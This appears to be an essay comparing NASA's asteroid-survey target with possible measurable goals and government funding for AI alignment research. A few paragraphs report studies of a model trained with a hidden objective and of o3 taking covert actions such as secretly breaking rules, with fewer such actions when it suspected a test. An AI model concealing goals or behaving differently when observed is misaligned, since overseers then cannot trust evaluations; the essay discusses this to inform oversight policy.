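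AI may also speed up alignment research, but METR's results give some reason for doubt. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Developers have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers during training. Alignment research, however, depends heavily on designing good tests and judging unclear results. For now, AI may therefore do more to speed up the development of powerful systems than to make them safe. This makes it risky to delay funding human researchers in the hope that AI will soon do their work.

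## Whether alignment research has a measurable goal and an agency that wants it

A new alignment program could start quickly only if Congress knew what to ask for and an agency was eager to do the work. Planetary defense had a clear goal for years before NASA's leaders wanted to pay much for it. In Britain, a government institute already funds alignment research, but nobody has found a goal for it as clear as the asteroid survey's. American agencies have so far shown less interest in funding it.

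### How astronomers count what they have not found

Survey completeness is the number of objects in the catalog divided by the number that exist. Astronomers have to estimate the second number because it includes asteroids nobody has seen.

One method uses asteroids that telescopes find twice. Suppose the catalog lists 400 asteroids above a certain size. A new telescope searches without using the catalog and sees 100, of which 40 turn out to be listed already. If the telescope was equally likely to see any asteroid, the catalog contains about 40 percent of them, and the total is:

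400 / 0.40 = 1,000

Finding 90 percent of the asteroids means finding 900, so astronomers have 500 left to find. They estimate the total much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging some and checking how many of the next catch have tags.

But telescopes detect bright asteroids more easily than dark ones. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 are bright and 500 are dark, and the catalog has 400 of the bright ones but only 50 of the dark ones, which makes it 45 percent complete. The new telescope has the same bias, so its 100 consist of 90 bright and 10 dark. About 72 of the bright ones and 1 of the dark ones will already be in the catalog. Astronomers who ignored the bias would conclude that the catalog was 73 percent complete.

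To avoid this mistake, astronomers measure how well each survey detects different kinds of asteroid. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) uses 10,033 nights of data from nine surveys to show how likely each survey was to detect an asteroid of a given brightness and apparent speed. Astronomers can then invent a population of asteroids, simulate which of them the surveys would have detected, and adjust the population until the simulated detections match the real ones. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), the predecessor of NEOMOD 3, divides the number of asteroids in the catalog by the modeled number at each level of brightness.

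*The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav 2023) estimated that about 38 percent of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters had been found. Nugent and colleagues averaged several estimates and got 46 percent, which implies a total of 22,800 objects, compared with about 20,000 in the latest NEOMOD model. Depending on which total is right, 90 percent is 18,000 or 20,500 asteroids. Congress wrote the goal as a percentage, so it did not have to choose a total, and the number NASA has to find changes whenever the estimate does.

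An estimate of the total number of objects also lets engineers predict what a telescope will achieve before anyone builds it. Grav expects NEO Surveyor to detect about 77 percent of the objects already in the catalog. The catalog is 38 percent complete, so the 23 percent of it that the telescope would miss is about 9 percent of all objects. The telescope should detect just over two-thirds of all objects, and adding that 9 percent should make the combined catalog about 76 percent complete after five years.

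All this assumes that the missing asteroids resemble the known ones. Nugent and colleagues think they do, and call the undiscovered asteroids "known unknowns," because the impact rate they calculated from known orbits was close to earlier estimates. A large group on very different orbits could exist only if every survey so far had the same unnoticed blind spot.

### What alignment researchers could count

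The obvious counterpart would be to find 90 percent of the ways in which an AI model could do serious harm. Researchers could at least start a catalog. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a catalog of 10,000 entries could contain nearly all of the flaws or a tiny fraction of them. Developers also replace their models every few months, so part of the catalog would soon be out of date.

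The method of counting repeats might help. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many bugs their reviewers missed. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in an AI model, a second team finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is:

40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the teams have found 70 different faults out of an estimated 100, so about 30 remain. However, two teams with similar training will try similar things. If the model has another 100 faults that appear only in situations neither team thought of, the estimate will still be 100. Astronomers can correct for the dark asteroids they miss because they know how light and telescopes work, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of which faults their tests will miss.

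Researchers can create a known number of faults to find by planting them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data, did not. A few dozen such models would give Congress a target that auditors could check.

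This is probably the best candidate for a numerical goal, but it measures how well researchers find planted faults. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to recognize. The test could not show whether a team that finds 90 percent of the planted faults would find half of the accidental ones or nearly all of them.

A more serious obstacle is that models, unlike asteroids, can behave differently when they detect a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

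The measured reduction is 97 percent, which would satisfy almost any target. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. If Congress made the 0.4 percent figure a legal goal, a developer could meet it partly by training a model that was better at recognizing tests.

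Measuring what AI can do is easier than measuring what it would do unobserved, but METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. To compare a model with people on a week-long task, testers have to pay skilled people for a week and then judge work that may have no single right answer.

AI developers' own targets avoid these problems by being vague. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal of being able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027 through interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside the model. The goal has a deadline, and "most" suggests a percentage, but nobody can calculate that percentage without knowing the total number of problems, which is unknown.

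A company can also abandon its goal. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, then disbanded it less than a year later. NASA's 2005 goal is still in force because it is written into law.

Congress could instead set a goal for how much testing is done, such as having independent testers examine 90 percent of the most powerful new models before release. This would be easy to count, since there are only a few such models each year. But a superficial test would count as much as a thorough one. A similar goal for NASA would be to point telescopes at 90 percent of the sky, whether or not they could detect asteroids.

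The lack of a good measure also makes it hard to decide how much to spend. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed authorizing $100 million a year for the main federal office that tests AI models, instead of the $20 million in his own bill. Roll Call reports that he withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the office needed.

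### What governments spend now

Most government spending on AI safety does not go to alignment research. Governments test, for example, whether an AI model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Such testing is important, but a model that helps may be doing what its user intends.

| Program | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, partly private | Alignment research |
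| UK systemic safety grants | About £4 million | Effects of AI on essential services and society |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Testing and standards |
| Other AI work at NIST, 2026 | At least $45 million | Research and measurement |
| US National Science Foundation safety grants | $20 million | Safety of AI systems |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | AI safety research |
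| European Commission contracts, 2025 | About €9 million | Assessing risks from general-purpose AI |

Britain has the clearest example of a government program for alignment. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The total later rose to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The first round funded more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also receive computing time and advice from the institute's alignment team (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*).

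Not all of this is public money. Without OpenAI's contribution, a little over £21 million remains, including support from other companies and from charities. But the total leaves out what Britain spends on the institute's own researchers. The institute grew out of a taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. It now has more than 100 technical staff, though only some work on alignment.

The Alignment Project has little funding compared with planetary defense, even counting the private contributions. Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope about eight times as much for 2026 alone.

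The project may also have been a one-off. In February 2026, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* reported that a second round of grants was due later that year. The institute now says on its website that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university group that cannot count on a second grant will hesitate to hire people for more than a year or two, so irregular funding may add fewer researchers to the field than the same amount spread over several years.

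The UK AI Security Institute's £4 million of systemic safety grants funded research on what happens when hospitals, power grids and other essential services depend on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). That research is separate from alignment.

In the United States, NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models and helps develop standards. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the center (Federal Budget IQ). Better tests would help alignment researchers, but the center's main job is not to invent alignment methods.

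The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed a research program closer to alignment, covering interpretability, control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would lead it with help from NIST's center and the National Science Foundation. The plan did not include a budget for the program.

Canada and the European Union mostly pay for broader safety work, though Canada's institute helps fund the Alignment Project. The European contracts are meant to help officials enforce the EU's AI law, including by assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

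The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 adds nothing to these totals. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Good auditors may find faults the companies missed, but the accord provides no public money for research on how to fix them.

### Safety, security and competition

Casey Dreier argued that NASA's asteroid budget grew when the work served other aims, and governments also give other reasons for funding AI research. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment would remove a lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to using AI, and maintain the country's "competitive edge." In the same announcement, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges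 of our time.

American politicians talk more about competition. In April 2026, members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI work, including testing and interpretability, to preserve the country's lead in AI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites "American competitiveness" as the reason for AI research. The House version directs the National Science Foundation to prioritize research that serves national security, particularly on AI and quantum computing (Villafranca, *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026)).

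These statements are weak evidence of what the money was for, because politicians say similar things about nearly everything in the bill. For example, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* cites American leadership and the race with China to justify sending astronauts to the Moon.

The names of the two institutes are a slightly better test. Both began as AI Safety Institutes. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025 and said the new name reflected a focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The bill that the House science committee approved in 2026 would change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

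If dropping "safety" had attracted money, the American center's budget should have grown. But Congress had also limited it to $10 million for 2024, under the old name. Britain launched the Alignment Project five months after its name change, so an institute focused on security could still fund alignment, but we can't tell whether the new name made the money easier to get.

Other aims may have more influence on which research governments fund. A government that wants businesses to trust AI may pay to make office software more reliable, which developers already have good reason to do. A government worried about security may concentrate on hackers and terrorists. Neither would necessarily pay for research on whether a highly capable model might deceive its own developers.

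Competition could also favor faster AI over safer AI. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, while its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

NIST would be the natural American agency to take on a measurable alignment goal. Its mission is to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness through "measurement science, standards, and technology," according to a July hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Designing a fair test for hidden faults in a model fits that mission well, more so than research on how to build a model without them. NIST is also helping to speed up the use of AI through centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which joined a national AI program in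 August (NIST, 2026).

The National Science Foundation is better suited to funding new methods, because it already gives grants to university researchers, but alignment research would need its own budget line there. A second bill that the House science committee approved in June, by 29 votes to 0, would also help by making permanent a program that gives academic researchers access to computing power. Obernolte argued that otherwise only large companies might be able to do advanced AI research.

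DARPA may have the most practical need for alignment, since the armed forces cannot safely use an AI system that might ignore orders. It is also used to funding research that may fail. But military research can be secret, and an alignment method that other developers never see would protect very few people.

### NASA, NIST and the science foundation in one bill

NASA, NIST and the National Science Foundation get their money from the same annual bill, written by one subcommittee in the House and another in the Senate. Alignment research at NIST or the National Science Foundation would therefore compete with NASA's NEO Surveyor for money. Research at DARPA would not, because DARPA's money comes from the defense bill.

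The table compares their funding in millions of dollars. A dash means that these sources give no separate amount.

| | 2026 | 2027 request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 24,438 | 18,829 | 24,438 | About 24,900 |
| NEO Surveyor | 300 | 284 | 284 | – |
| National Science Foundation | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 | About 8,800 |
| NIST research | 844 | 729 | 725 | – |
| NIST's AI center | Up to 10 | – | – | – |

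Most of the NASA and National Science Foundation figures come from Villafranca, and the Senate figures come from the committee's Republicans. The NIST research figures come from *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, by the House Appropriations Committee's Democrats. They exclude community projects, which members of Congress request for particular places. The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, but that is a total and can't be compared with the research figures.

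The House would keep NASA's total budget flat while cutting the National Science Foundation by 20 percent and NIST's research by 14 percent. It would also cut NASA's science programs by 17 percent but give NEO Surveyor everything the White House requested. The Senate bill would give the National Science Foundation about as much as in 2026.

An alignment program would be a small expense for the subcommittees but a large one for NIST. The House bill totals $77.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for the AI center would be about 0.13 percent of that, but nearly 14 percent of NIST's research money. Unless Congress raised NIST's total, the agency would have to take most of the money from its other laboratories, whose managers would have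 good reason to object.

The center has political support. The House science committee voted unanimously for the bill to establish it in law, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favored authorizing more than $20 million a year. FedScoop (2026) reports that Kratsios told Obernolte the center "can certainly benefit from more resources." NASA, by contrast, resisted the larger asteroid search that the committee wanted in 2002.

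But the committee can only authorize spending, and NASA waited until 2012 for the $20 million a year that the committee's 2005 asteroid bill had proposed.

Congress may not settle the 2027 amounts until spring. The White House has asked for a stopgap law lasting until March 31, with 44 exceptions to the usual flat funding, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*. One exception would give NASA's Moon program another $2 billion. Unless another exception covers the AI center, the center will probably stay at its 2026 rate of no more than $10 million a year until then.
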